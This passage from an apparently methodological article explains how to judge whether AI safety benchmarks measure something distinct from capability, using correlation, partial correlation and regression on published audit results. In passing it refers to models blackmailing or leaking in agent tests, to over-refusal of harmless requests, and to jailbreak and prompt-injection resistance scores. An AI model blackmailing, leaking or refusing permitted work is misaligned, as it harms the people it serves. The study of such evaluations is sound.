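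More capable models don't always produce more valid outputs. GPT-5 gave usable answers on only 20.1% of R-Judge's records, and Wang and colleagues excluded it from their analysis of that benchmark. Faulty instructions can also cause invalid answers. The instructions for the reasoning test bAbI required one-word answers, but 52 of the 1,000 questions that Desai and colleagues used needed two words, such as "west north" for a route. Of their 53 models, 47 got all 52 wrong.

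A refusal may be a valid safety result but look like a lack of knowledge. Desai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers on tests with objectively correct answers, including WMDP, where lower accuracy counts as safer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of 1,000 WMDP questions. A model can therefore get a good safety score because it lacks dangerous knowledge or because it declines to share it. Models that lack the knowledge are usually less capable, but a highly capable model can also refuse.

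### Agreement between tests of the same property

In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed judging a test by its correlations with several others. A test has convergent validity if it correlates strongly with other tests of the same property, and discriminant validity if it correlates less with tests of different properties. Correlating a safety benchmark only with capability scores checks part of its discriminant validity but not its convergent validity.

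Campbell and Fiske's method measures several properties, each in several formats, and compares the scores. Suppose researchers test honesty and caution with both multiple-choice and open questions. The two honesty tests should agree more with each other than the multiple-choice honesty test does with the multiple-choice caution test. If they don't, the format may be affecting the scores more than the property is.

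Desai and colleagues adapted this approach to AI benchmarks, few of which have been validated. Of the 56 benchmarks they sorted by concept, 17 test capability and 39 test safety. They dropped four benchmarks on which the best models barely beat the median model, and four on which answer formats appeared to distort the rankings. To check for format effects, they compared how each benchmark ranked only three models with those models' ranking in HELM, an earlier collection of results. Two unrelated rankings of three models match one time in six, so the check could easily have kept a faulty benchmark or dropped a sound one.

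Among the 48 remaining benchmarks, the average correlation between tests of the same concept was 0.29 higher for capability than for safety. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. The difference between capability and safety was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so the inclusion of older models doesn't explain it.

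The analysis of individual answers gave a similar result. Giving each benchmark its own ability improved AUC by 0.032 for pairs within a safety concept, compared with 0.012 for pairs within a capability concept.

Noise probably can't explain the weakest agreement. To reduce a true correlation of 0.80 to 0.20, two equally reliable tests would each need a reliability of 0.25, far below anything in the audit. More likely, researchers use words such as "bias" for several different properties. Desai and colleagues make the same point and don't treat weak agreement as proof of a bad benchmark. They compare it to the Apgar score for newborns, which combines five signs of health that needn't rise and fall together.

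Capability benchmarks for different concepts, such as knowledge and reasoning, correlated as strongly as benchmarks for the same concept, apart from those for summarisation. This supports using a single capability score, but also means that the benchmarks' labels are a poor guide to which skill they measure.

The evidence that safety benchmarks measure capability is weaker. For the benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour that Desai and colleagues found closer to capability than to other safety concepts, the average difference in correlation was only 0.04, ignoring signs. The study's robustness check was lenient because it counted any positive difference as support.

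The case against BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias is stronger, since it was clearly closer to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. But that score averages BBQ's ambiguous questions with "disambiguated" ones, in which the text supplies the answer. Ren and colleagues found that, among chat models, accuracy on the disambiguated questions has a 76.8% correlation with capability, compared with −37.3% for the ambiguous ones. Much of the resemblance to reasoning tests may therefore come from the disambiguated questions, which partly test reading. This matters because, according to Desai and colleagues, BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark used in the releases of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

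DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, correlated more strongly with knowledge than with bias, by 0.14 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.24). Models in this test predict whether a person with a given age, sex, race and education earns more than $50,000, and they score worse if their answers differ between groups. A model with more knowledge of historical inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score. The correlation with knowledge is negative, so a benchmark can depend heavily on capability even when more capable models score worse on it.

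### Shared formats

Desai and colleagues also found that gender and race versions of the same bias test agreed far more than different tests of gender bias did, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. The design of a bias test therefore affects the ranking of models more than the target group does. If the tests measured racial bias and gender bias as distinct properties, different tests of gender bias should have agreed more.

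A regression on tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal predicted the correlation between two benchmarks from whether they shared a concept and whether they shared a format. With three formats (multiple choice, exact match and grading by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats (graded by a language model or not), it was 0.526 for format and −0.058 for concept.

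This regression is weaker evidence than the comparison of bias tests. Language models graded every refusal test in it except a multiple-choice one, and none of the reasoning or comprehension tests. Sharing a judge was therefore nearly the same as being a refusal test, so the large coefficient for format could partly reflect a real difference between refusal and capability. The multiple-choice refusal test did group with other multiple-choice tests, as expected if format affects the scores, but it is only one benchmark.

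Tests can also share questions. AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ use altered questions from GLUE, an older language test, to check whether models can still answer them. Ren and colleagues found that scores on the original GLUE questions have a 61.7% correlation with capability, compared with 65.5% for AdvGLUE and 45.8% for AdvGLUE++. They conclude that the alterations do little to separate the tests from capability. With 26 models, the lower correlation for AdvGLUE++ could be due to chance, so it is not clear evidence of separation.

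### What a low correlation can mean

A low correlation with capability can mean that a benchmark measures one distinct property, mixes several properties or contains mostly noise. Two further checks help distinguish these possibilities.

| Explanation | Random halves of the benchmark | Other tests of the same property |
|---|---|---|
| One distinct property | Agree | Agree with the benchmark |
| Several properties in one score | Usually agree | Agree with some parts of it |
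| Mostly noise | Disagree | Agree weakly, if at all |

Suppose a safety score averages two unrelated parts with equal variance, one correlated with capability at 0.60 and the other at −0.30. The overall correlation is (0.60 − 0.30)/√2, or 0.21, which hides two stronger correlations with opposite signs. Scores on random halves of the benchmark would still agree, because each half contains both parts. Researchers have to split the benchmark by question type to find the mixture, as in the audit's comparison of blackmail with leaking.

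Desai and colleagues scored models on refusal of harmful requests and over-refusal of harmless ones, with higher scores being better on both, and found an average correlation of −0.42 between the two. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so an overall score that averaged the two would cancel out much of the difference between a cautious model and a permissive one.

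Over-refusal has a better claim to be a distinct property when it is kept separate. OR-Bench correlates more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with capability tests, although sharing a format and a judge with those over-refusal tests probably inflates the correlation. The refusal tests offer a stronger comparison because nearly all of them also use open answers and a language-model judge. That shared format alone should make their scores correlate positively with over-refusal scores, yet the correlation is negative. A judge that misclassified some models' ordinary answers as refusals could create a negative correlation by raising those models' refusal scores and lowering their over-refusal scores. But when Desai and colleagues replaced the judge on four of the benchmarks, the correlation moved only from −0.42 to −0.48.

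## Partial correlation and regression with controls

Across the twelve hypothetical models released over three years, capability and safety have a correlation of 0.83, but within any one year the correlation is zero. Grouping models by year works because each year has four of them, but hardly any two models have the same value of a factor such as size. Partial correlation estimates what the correlation would be if such a factor, called the control, did not vary.

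### How the adjustment works

For the twelve models, with release year as the control, the steps are:

1. Fit a line that predicts capability from release year, and subtract each model's predicted capability from its actual score.
2. Do the same for safety.
3. Correlate the two sets of leftovers, or residuals.

The predicted capability scores are 40, 55 and 70 for the three years, so every model has a capability residual of −5 or 5. The predicted safety scores are 50, 60 and 70, which leaves residuals of −4 or 4. Each combination of residuals occurs equally often, so the partial correlation is zero.

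With a single control z, a formula gives the same answer from the three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Release year correlates at 0.93 with capability and 0.90 with safety. The product of these correlations is 0.83, which equals the correlation between capability and safety, so the numerator of the partial correlation is zero. With several controls, researchers regress capability and safety separately on all the controls together and correlate the residuals.

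The method removes only the part of each score that varies linearly with the control. If developers adopted a much better form of safety training in a single year, a line fitted across all years would leave part of the resulting jump in the residuals.

In their audit of safety benchmarks for AI agents, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on capability and on the two scores of interest, regressed the two sets of score ranks on the capability ranks, and calculated a Spearman correlation between the residuals. This can give a slightly different result from putting three Spearman correlations into the partial correlation formula, because it ranks the residuals again.

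### Two different questions

Researchers use partial correlation to ask two questions that are easy to confuse.

Partial correlation and regression with controls test whether capability and safety scores are still related among models with the same release date, size or developer. If the correlation disappears after this adjustment, that suggests something else produced it, such as better safety training in newer models.

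Controlling for capability can also show whether two safety tests correlate among equally capable models, or whether a safety test predicts some outcome beyond what capability already predicts. If the correlation between two safety tests disappears with this control, the tests had nothing in common except capability.

Suppose that two safety tests each correlate at 0.80 with capability and at 0.64 with each other. The correlation between the tests with capability held fixed is (0.64 − 0.64)/0.36, or zero. Yet each test still correlates with capability at 0.62 when the other test is held fixed. Two benchmarks can therefore be unrelated to each other after adjusting for capability even though both depend heavily on it.

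### The audit's adjusted results

Wang and colleagues asked the second question about three safety scores and three outcomes: success at 40 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, avoiding blackmail or leaks, and resisting jailbreaks. They controlled for the average of MMLU and GPQA. The table gives the adjusted correlations, with 95% intervals from resampling developers.

| Safety score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail or leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
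|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity | −0.09 (−0.62 to +0.41) | +0.37 (−0.16 to +0.74) | −0.11 (−0.73 to +0.56) |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 (−0.28 to +0.62) | +0.28 (−0.30 to +0.57) | +0.21 (−0.36 to +0.67) |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 (−0.79 to +0.23) | +0.13 (−0.39 to +0.59) | +0.72 (+0.17 to +0.97) |

None of the three safety scores had a detectable link with task success. With 19 or 20 models, the intervals are so wide that safer agents could be considerably better or worse at ordinary tasks.

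The correlation of +0.37 between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks depends on the scoring rule. It falls to +0.04 for the same 20 models when balanced accuracy replaces specificity. Among the 18 models with complete data, the correlation is +0.41 with specificity and −0.46 with recall.

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance has an interval that excludes zero. Its p-value was 0.0005 in a test that shuffled the residuals among models, which remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all nine comparisons. However, shuffling treats related models as independent.

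Adjusting for capability probably made little difference to this result, because capability correlates only weakly with both safety measures. Its correlation with jailbreak resistance is +0.08 across 21 models. Its correlation with AgentHarm safety is about +0.12, based on the GPQA scores that developers reported for 18 of those models. By the partial correlation formula, the unadjusted correlation must also have been about 0.7.

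The two tests agree at least partly because they measure much the same behaviour. AgentHarm gives an agent harmful tasks, and the jailbreak test gives a model harmful requests, so a model trained to refuse both will do well on both tests. Holding capability fixed does not remove this shared content. Wang and colleagues gave seven language models neutral descriptions of the tests and asked which property each test measured, and all seven chose blocking harm for both. Researchers who had already seen the results wrote the definitions of the properties, but the overlap is also clear from the tests themselves. Both tests also use graders from OpenAI, although replacing the AgentHarm score with a refusal rate judged by Gemini lowered the correlation only to +0.67.

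The result is therefore good evidence that two tests of harmful compliance agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. It is much weaker evidence of a general tendency to be safe. If AgentHarm measured such a tendency, it should also have predicted which models avoid blackmail and leaks, but its correlation with avoiding them was only +0.13. The difference between +0.72 and +0.13 is uncertain, since resampling developers gives an interval of 0.00 to 1.10.

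A tendency to refuse everything could also make the two tests agree. AgentHarm safety had an adjusted correlation of only +0.01 with compliance on XSTest's harmless prompts, which counts against this explanation. But with 17 models, the usual formula gives a confidence interval of about ±0.50 around that estimate.

The adjusted correlation is also uncertain because Command-R and Qwen-2.5-7B have jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm scores. Wang and colleagues tried every possible pair of AgentHarm scores for the two models, and the adjusted correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78. However, if both models had scored 0.90, the developer-level interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90. A score of 0.90 is plausible for a weak model, since AgentHarm counts failed attempts as safe and Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.89.

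### The choice of control in three studies

How much a correlation falls after adjustment depends on which variables the researchers control for. Three recent studies illustrate this, though all three concern capability tests rather than safety tests.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* adjusted for model size, which lowered the average correlation between BBH subtasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The thesis argues that size predicts performance so strongly that a general factor extracted from benchmark scores is largely a proxy for size. The remaining correlation suggests that size does not fully explain why subtask scores correlate. Models of the same size still differ in training data and methods, and those that do well on one subtask tend to do well on others.

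In *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models*, Gabburo, Baiamonte and colleagues (2026) adjusted for general ability instead. They tested 45 models on 13 tasks involving images of documents, such as transcribing a page, summarising it or answering questions about a table. For each pair of tasks, they controlled for each model's average score on the remaining tasks. This reduced the mean correlation between tasks from 0.66 to 0.09, and they concluded that the tasks measure separable skills.

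But a single general ability would also produce a fall of that size. If every pair of tasks correlated at 0.66, each task in a pair would correlate at 0.79 with the average of the other 11 tasks. The partial correlation would then be (0.66 − 0.63)/(1 − 0.63), or 0.08. The fall from 0.66 to 0.09 therefore shows that the tasks share little beyond general ability, but each task's scores could still reflect only general ability plus noise.

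Comparing pairs of tasks gives better evidence for separate skills. After adjustment, the seven pairs of similar tasks had an average correlation of 0.38, compared with 0.07 for the other 71 pairs (one-sided p = 0.009). The p-value is approximate because the test shuffled the pairs as if they were independent, but each task belongs to 12 of them. Specialised models may also contribute to the difference. The transcription model dots.ocr scored 75.6 on extracting text but 0.3 on extracting names and other entities, because it answers every prompt in its own layout format.

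In the third study, *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested whether scores on machine-translated versions of MMLU predict how models perform on tests written in Swedish, Danish, Norwegian, Estonian or Lithuanian. Larger models with better command of a language will score higher on both kinds of test, so they controlled for the logarithm of a model's parameter count and its score on Belebele, a reading test in the same language. The sample had 29 models from 17 families.

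| Test written in the language | Variance explained by the controls | Extra variance explained by translated MMLU | Partial correlation | Family deletions in which the link stays significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (Swedish exams) | 86% | 12.8% | 0.94 | 17 of 17 |
| INCLUDE (Lithuanian exams) | 89% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 17 of 17 |
| NRK-Quiz (Norwegian quiz) | 93% | 4.1% | 0.79 | 17 of 17 |
| Exam-ET (Estonian exams) | 95% | 2.4% | 0.73 | 17 of 17 |
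| INCLUDE (Estonian exams) | 82% | 5.9% | 0.57 | 16 of 17 |
| DanishCitizenTest | 95% | 0.9% | 0.43 | 14 of 17 |
| SwedishFacts | 35% | 3.5% | 0.23 | 0 of 17 |

The squared partial correlation is the extra variance a predictor explains, divided by the variance the controls left unexplained. This is why translated MMLU has a much higher partial correlation with Exam-ET than with SwedishFacts, even though it adds less to the prediction of Exam-ET scores. The controls leave only about 5% of the variance in Exam-ET scores unexplained, and translated MMLU explains about half of that. For SwedishFacts, the controls leave 65% unexplained, and translated MMLU explains about a twentieth of that. A high partial correlation can therefore account for only a very small part of the differences between models.

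For the last column, Thellmann and colleagues removed each model family in turn and tested the coefficient of translated MMLU in the regression. In any one sample, testing this coefficient is equivalent to testing whether the partial correlation is zero. The result for the Danish test lost significance after removing any one of the Cohere, Llama or Qwen families, and the result for INCLUDE in Estonian lost significance after removing Qwen. These checks show which findings depend on one family, but they still treat the remaining models as independent.

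The null result for SwedishFacts is also uncertain. With 29 models and two controls, a partial correlation of 0.23 has a 95% interval of about −0.16 to 0.56. SwedishFacts is the only one of the seven tests without multiple-choice answers, so its format, as well as its questions about Swedish people and events, could explain the weak relation.

Adding a control can make a relation look stronger. When Thellmann and colleagues also controlled for scores on the English MMLU, the coefficient for the Danish test rose from 0.31 to 0.57.

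### Noisy and incomplete controls

An imperfect measure of capability removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose that two safety scores each correlate at 0.80 with true capability and have nothing else in common, so that they correlate with each other at 0.64. If the measured capability score has a reliability of 0.70, its correlation with each safety score is 0.80 × √0.70, or 0.67. The partial correlation is then

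$$\frac{0.64-0.67^2}{1-0.67^2} \approx 0.35$$

when it should be zero.

| Reliability of the capability score | Correlation left between the two safety scores |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 |

Testing more models makes the error more likely, because a larger sample estimates the wrong quantity more precisely. With a reliability of 0.70, a test at the 5% level would find a false link between the safety scores about 40% of the time with 26 models and about 95% of the time with 100. *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Jacob Westfall and Tal Yarkoni, 2016) describes this problem in psychology.

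In the audit, MMLU and GPQA had reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97, so random noise in the control is a minor concern. A bigger concern is that both test knowledge and reasoning, while agents also need to plan and use tools. If the average of MMLU and GPQA correlated at 0.80 with the ability that matters for agents, it would work as badly as a control with a reliability of 0.64, and a correlation of 0.39 would remain in the example. Wang and colleagues therefore describe every adjusted result as conditional on this capability measure.

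An imperfect control usually gives a correlation somewhere between the unadjusted and the fully adjusted one, so the result can be too low as well as too high. More capable models tended to do better on InjecAgent but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks, which would push the correlation between those two scores down. If the control for capability removed only part of this effect, the adjusted correlation of +0.28 is too low.

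Release date has the same weakness when researchers use it as a proxy for safety training. Researchers may know the date exactly, but two models released on the same day can have been trained very differently.

If researchers know the reliability R of the control, they can correct the formula:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{R\,r_{xy} - r_{xz}r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(R-r_{xz}^2)(R-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

In the example, the true reliability of R = 0.70 gives a partial correlation of zero, but a mistaken estimate of 0.80 gives 0.18. The correction is therefore only as accurate as the reliability estimate, which has to come from a similar range of models.

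A more complete solution is to model capability as an unobserved variable that several benchmarks measure with error, as Westfall and Yarkoni recommend. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* does this with a "structured capabilities model", in which model size influences capabilities, which in turn influence benchmark scores. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, it predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method that ignores measurement error. Such statistical models have many parameters, so they suit large leaderboards better than samples of 20 or 30 AI models.

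### When the control is almost the same as capability

Controlling for a variable gives imprecise estimates when that variable is strongly correlated with capability, a problem called collinearity. Among the base models that Ren and colleagues tested, capability and training compute correlate at 96.5%. Treated as a Pearson correlation, that figure implies that compute accounts for 0.965², or 93%, of the variance in capability, leaving 7% for estimating how capability relates to safety at a given level of compute. The standard error of the slope for capability is therefore about 1/√0.07, or 3.8, times what it would be if capability and compute were uncorrelated.

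Noise could also make up much of that 7%. If the capability score had a reliability of 0.96, four of the seven percentage points would be noise.

When capability and compute are very highly correlated, small differences between their correlations with a safety score have large effects on the partial correlation. If a safety score correlated at 0.70 with capability and 0.66 with compute, its partial correlation with capability would be 0.32. If the two values were swapped, it would be −0.08. A sample of 27 models cannot reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.66.

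Collinearity is a property of the model sample, so a more sophisticated regression cannot remove it. If every model with more compute is also more capable, the data contain almost no information about the separate effects of compute and capability. Thellmann and colleagues found substantial overlap among size, language proficiency and translated MMLU, and therefore describe their coefficients as approximate.

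### Controls that are consequences

A control is useful when it affects both variables. It can be misleading when the variables affect it.

Suppose that greater capability makes models follow instructions better, and that better instruction-following makes them safer. Suppose also that capability correlates at 0.80 with instruction-following, which correlates at 0.70 with safety. If there is no other connection, capability and safety correlate at 0.56. Controlling for instruction-following reduces this correlation to zero, even though greater capability does improve safety, because the control removes the only route by which it does so.

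The partial correlation was also zero in the release-year example, but there researchers would be right to conclude that capability had no effect. Because the same result is consistent with opposite conclusions, they need other evidence to decide which variable influences which.

Controlling for a variable that both capability and safety influence can create a correlation between them when none existed. Suppose capability and safety are uncorrelated, but users prefer models with more of either, so user ratings correlate at 0.60 with each. Controlling for the rating gives a partial correlation of (0 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), or −0.56. Among models with the same rating, the less capable ones tend to be safer, because greater safety offsets the effect of lower capability on the rating. Selecting models on a combination of both scores has the same effect.

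| Control | What the adjusted correlation between capability and safety describes | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | Models of the same age | Date is only a rough guide to safety training |
| Size or compute | Models that are more or less capable than others of their size | It removes capability gains that come from size |
| Developer or family | Models from the same developer or family | Few models per group |
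| User rating | Equally popular models | Capability and safety may both affect the rating |

Size is a cause of capability, so controlling for it is legitimate but changes what the correlation measures. The result describes capability gains that come from better data or training, and is little evidence about the effect of making models larger. Size is also hard to define, because many models activate only some of their parameters for each word. Llama-4-Scout, for example, has 109 billion parameters but uses 17 billion at a time. Thellmann and colleagues used the total parameter count. Developers of closed models often do not publish either figure, so controlling for size can restrict a study to open models.

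### The cost of each control

Each control uses up some of the information in a sample. On Fisher's scale, the standard error of a partial correlation with k controls is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-k-3}}$$

Each control term added to the regression reduces precision as much as removing one model from the sample. Controlling for eight developers therefore reduces precision as much as removing seven models, because it requires seven terms, each estimating the difference between one developer and a reference developer.

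| Controls | Terms | Smallest correlation detectable with 26 models | Smallest correlation detectable with 18 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Release date | 1 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Release date, size and one other measure | 3 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Release date and eight developers | 8 | 0.62 | 0.79 |

These figures are for a true correlation that a test at the 5% significance level would detect 80% of the time. They understate the loss of statistical power from controlling for developer, because a developer with only one model adds nothing to a comparison between models from the same developer.

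Regressions with terms for many model families can also overstate how much family explains. Gabburo and colleagues report that parameter count accounts for 41% of the variance in models' average document scores, while model family accounts for 85%. Their main table divides the 45 models into 22 families, but 14 of these contain only one model, whose score the family average predicts perfectly. If the analysis used those families, labels assigned at random would explain about 48% (21/44) of the variance. The usual correction for the number of terms lowers the 85% to about 71% and the 41% to about 40%. Family still appears to matter more than size, but the gap is smaller than in the original figures.

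A researcher with 26 models can therefore include only one or two controls, chosen before seeing the results. Trying many sets of controls and reporting the most striking result is another form of multiple testing.

### Multilevel regression

Multilevel regression offers a cheaper way to account for families. It assumes that differences between families follow a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution, instead of estimating a separate, unrestricted term for every family. For model i in family f, a simple version is

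$$y_{if} = a + b_W(x_{if}-\bar{x}_f) + b_B\,\bar{x}_f + u_f + e_{if}$$

where y is safety, x is capability and x̄_f is the family's average capability. The regression returns four main results:

- b_W, the change in safety for each extra point of capability within a family.
- b_B, the corresponding change between family averages.
- The standard deviation of the family terms, u, which measures how much families differ in safety after allowing for capability.
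- The standard deviation of the individual deviations, e.

In the hypothetical families K, L and M, whose larger models are less safe, the within-family slope b_W is −0.5 and the between-family slope b_B is +0.75. Many analyses use a single slope for both. If the part of safety that capability does not explain has a correlation of 0.5 between models in the same family, that single slope would be 0.125, which describes neither relation. Estimating the two slopes separately avoids this problem.

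The method also estimates a term for each family and shrinks it towards zero, more strongly when the family has few models. If the variance is the same between and within families, the estimate for a family with n models is n/(n + 1) of its average deviation. A developer with one unusually safe model is therefore assigned half of that model's deviation, while a developer with eight models is assigned 89% of their average. This is sensible because a single model's score may be weak evidence about its developer's approach.

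The simple version assumes a straight line, an equal spread of scores around it, and the same slope within every family. The last assumption is doubtful in the audit, where the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was positive for OpenAI and Anthropic but strongly negative for Qwen. Researchers can let the slope vary by family, but then they must estimate how much it varies, and six developers with four to eight models each provide little information about that.

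Estimates of the spread between families are imprecise when the sample includes few families. With eight families, even if researchers knew each family's true average, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between families would run from about 0.7 to 2.0 times the estimate. The estimate of the slope between families would still rest on only eight averages.

Bayesian versions add prior assumptions about plausible values, which can keep such estimates from becoming absurd. *HiBayES* (2025), by Lennart Luettgau, Harry Coppock and colleagues, is a framework of this kind for AI evaluations, including those with fewer than 20 data points. It suits nested results, such as repeated attempts at tasks grouped into domains, and the same approach can group models by family. With so few data points, the results can depend heavily on the prior, so researchers need to check whether other reasonable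 priors change them.

A regression term for model family can also capture bias in the benchmark. Gabburo and colleagues used a Qwen model to generate the reference answers for their document benchmark. In a regression that controlled for model size, Qwen models scored 7.8 points higher than others. Their advantage averaged 8.7 points on tasks scored against the reference answers and 2.7 points on the two tasks scored in other ways. Part of the advantage therefore probably arose because Qwen models write in a similar style to the model that wrote the reference answers.

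Family terms are easier to estimate when many models share a base model. Fine-tuned versions of one base model inherit much of its ability on every benchmark, which can create correlations unrelated to the fine-tuning. Jikai Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, treated the base model as a confounder in an analysis of more than 1,500 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. After controlling for the base model, they proposed a causal order from general problem-solving through instruction-following to mathematics.

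If that order is right, instruction-following is partly a result of general ability, and controlling for instruction-following would hide some of general ability's effects. But the order depends on the causal model's assumptions, such as linear relations between capabilities, and the study's six benchmarks do not measure safety. A similar analysis of safety would need safety scores for many fine-tuned versions of each base model.

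## Comparisons that hold capability fixed by design

Researchers can use statistical controls to try to remove the influence of capability after collecting scores. They can also choose comparisons that reduce this influence from the start. They can test a model before and after changing it, compare different sizes of the same model, measure a new model against the trend of older ones, or follow a product line from release to release. Some of these comparisons let capability vary and hold the developer or the training recipe fixed instead.

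### Before-and-after comparison

The procedure is short:

1. Test one model's safety and capability.
2. Apply a safety method, such as further training on refusals.
3. Repeat both tests with the same questions, sampling settings and judge.
4. Report both changes.

Both versions share a developer, a base model and a release date, so none of these can explain the difference between them. The result is therefore evidence of how much the method improved safety on this model and how much it reduced capability.

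Asking both versions the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 mathematics questions correctly before safety training and 390 afterwards, losing 30 correct answers and gaining 20. The change is −2 percentage points, with a standard error of √(50 − 10²/500)/500, or 1.4 points. If each version answered a separate set of 500 questions, the standard error would be 2.6 points.

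*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way to make reasoning models safer, defines the cost of safety training as the fall in reasoning performance from the original model, or zero if there is no fall:

$$\text{safety tax} = \max(0,\ A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}})$$

where A is reasoning performance. This definition turns noise into an apparent cost. If safety training had no effect and the standard error were 1.4 points, the measured tax would still average about 0.6 points, because the formula discards chance gains and keeps chance losses. Reporting the signed change avoids the problem.

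*Safety Tax* (2025), which named the effect, tested safety training on reasoning models, including s1.1-32B. Training on the SafeChain dataset lowered harmfulness but also reduced accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Training on a second dataset, DirectRefusal, reduced both further.

*Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) compared safety methods on four reasoning models, which initially scored around 90% on GSM8K and 80% on MATH-500. SafeChain reduced accuracy by about 20% and still left a harmful-response rate of nearly 10% in most cases. The study's own method, SafeReAct, reduced the rate to nearly zero on two safety tests.

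The loss in capability from safety training depends on the training technique as well as the data. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) trained models to refuse harmful requests, then measured both their safety and their accuracy in mathematics, science and coding. It reports that models avoid this loss with LoRA, a technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA isn't sufficient by itself, though, since the 20% loss with SafeChain also came from LoRA training.

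Researchers can vary the amount of safety training too. *SafeMERGE* (2025) includes a test of SafeInstruct, which adds safety examples to the data used to fine-tune a model for some other task. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fine-tuned on GSM8K:

| Safety examples | Harmfulness on DirectHarm | Harmfulness on HexPhi | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 76.9 |
| 500 | 14.4 | 9.4 | 76.8 |
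| 1,000 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 77.2 |
| 2,500 | 12.5 | 7.2 | 77.4 |

Harmfulness on HexPhi fell by more than half while the GSM8K score hardly changed. This is better evidence that something other than mathematical ability can change the safety score than a low correlation with capability would be. It doesn't show that the model became safer in general, because training on safety examples that resemble the test prompts could improve the score without changing much else. The model was also being trained for GSM8K, so losses in other skills could have gone unnoticed.

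Researchers can also run the comparison in reverse, by raising a model's capability and checking whether its safety changes. *Safety Tax* reports that training models to reason raised their harmfulness scores by 43.7%, and that models with larger gains in GPQA accuracy generally had larger increases in harmfulness. But better reasoning may not be the cause, because fine-tuning on harmless material can also weaken a model's safety training.

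*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) separated the effect of fine-tuning content from the effect of the process by training models on two sets of harmless questions, with either the datasets' answers or the model's own answers. Training on the datasets' answers made the models much more harmful than training on their own answers, so most of the damage came from learning new content. A before-and-after study therefore needs a control model that receives the same amount of training on unrelated material. If safety training cuts the rate of harmful answers from 30% to 10% while control training raises it to 38%, the safety content has lowered the rate by 28 points rather than 20. The same study found that Llama-based models always gave more harmful answers on average at a higher temperature, the setting that controls randomness, so both tests have to use the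 same temperature.

A before-and-after comparison doesn't keep capability fixed if the method lowers it. A model that has lost 20% of its accuracy may score as safer partly because it has become worse at carrying out harmful requests. The results also come from very few models. Three of the four models in the SafeReAct study belong to the DeepSeek-R1 series, so the 20% loss may not apply to models trained in other ways.

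### Sizes within one family

Researchers isolate the effect of scale by testing several sizes of a model that share the same training data and methods, then plotting safety against capability or size. The comparison supports a claim about how scale affects safety for models trained that way.

The scores in Wang and colleagues' audit of agent-safety benchmarks allow some comparisons within size series, though the audit did not analyse these series itself. The InjecAgent columns give the percentage of attacks that each model resisted under the audit's three rules for invalid outputs.

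| Model | GPQA | AgentHarm safety | InjecAgent, invalid outputs left out | InjecAgent, counted as successful attacks | InjecAgent, counted as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 0.89 | 31.9 | 12.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 46.7 | 0.78 | 35.1 | 24.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 50.3 | 0.42 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 65.0 | 0.51 | 86.6 | 77.3 | 88.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 0.60 | 86.8 | 81.0 | 87.7 |

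On AgentHarm, the larger Llama model is less safe than the smaller one, whereas safety rises with size in the GPT-4.1 series. AgentHarm has only 44 tasks, so the standard errors of these differences could be as large as 0.08 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4.1, and either trend could be noise. On InjecAgent, the direction of the trend in both families depends on how invalid outputs are scored. Larger models look safer if invalid outputs count as successful attacks and less safe if they count as safe.

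Few model families have enough sizes to show a convincing trend. If safety were unrelated to size, the safety scores of three models would still consistently rise or fall with size one time in three. A series of eight, such as the Qwen-1.5 chat models, would need a rank correlation of about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the result would describe only Qwen-1.5. Comparing the smallest and largest models in several families tests whether a trend is general. Safety scores would have to change in the same direction in at least six families, since they would do so in all of five families by chance one time in sixteen.

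Comparing models of different sizes from the same series also assumes that the developer trained them all the same way. A developer may train its small models on the outputs of its largest one, or give them different safety training, and outsiders usually cannot check. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the whole series themselves, but only at sizes they can afford.

### Distance from the capability trend

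A new model often has no earlier version or smaller sibling that would make a fair comparison. Researchers can instead ask whether it is safer than its capability would predict:

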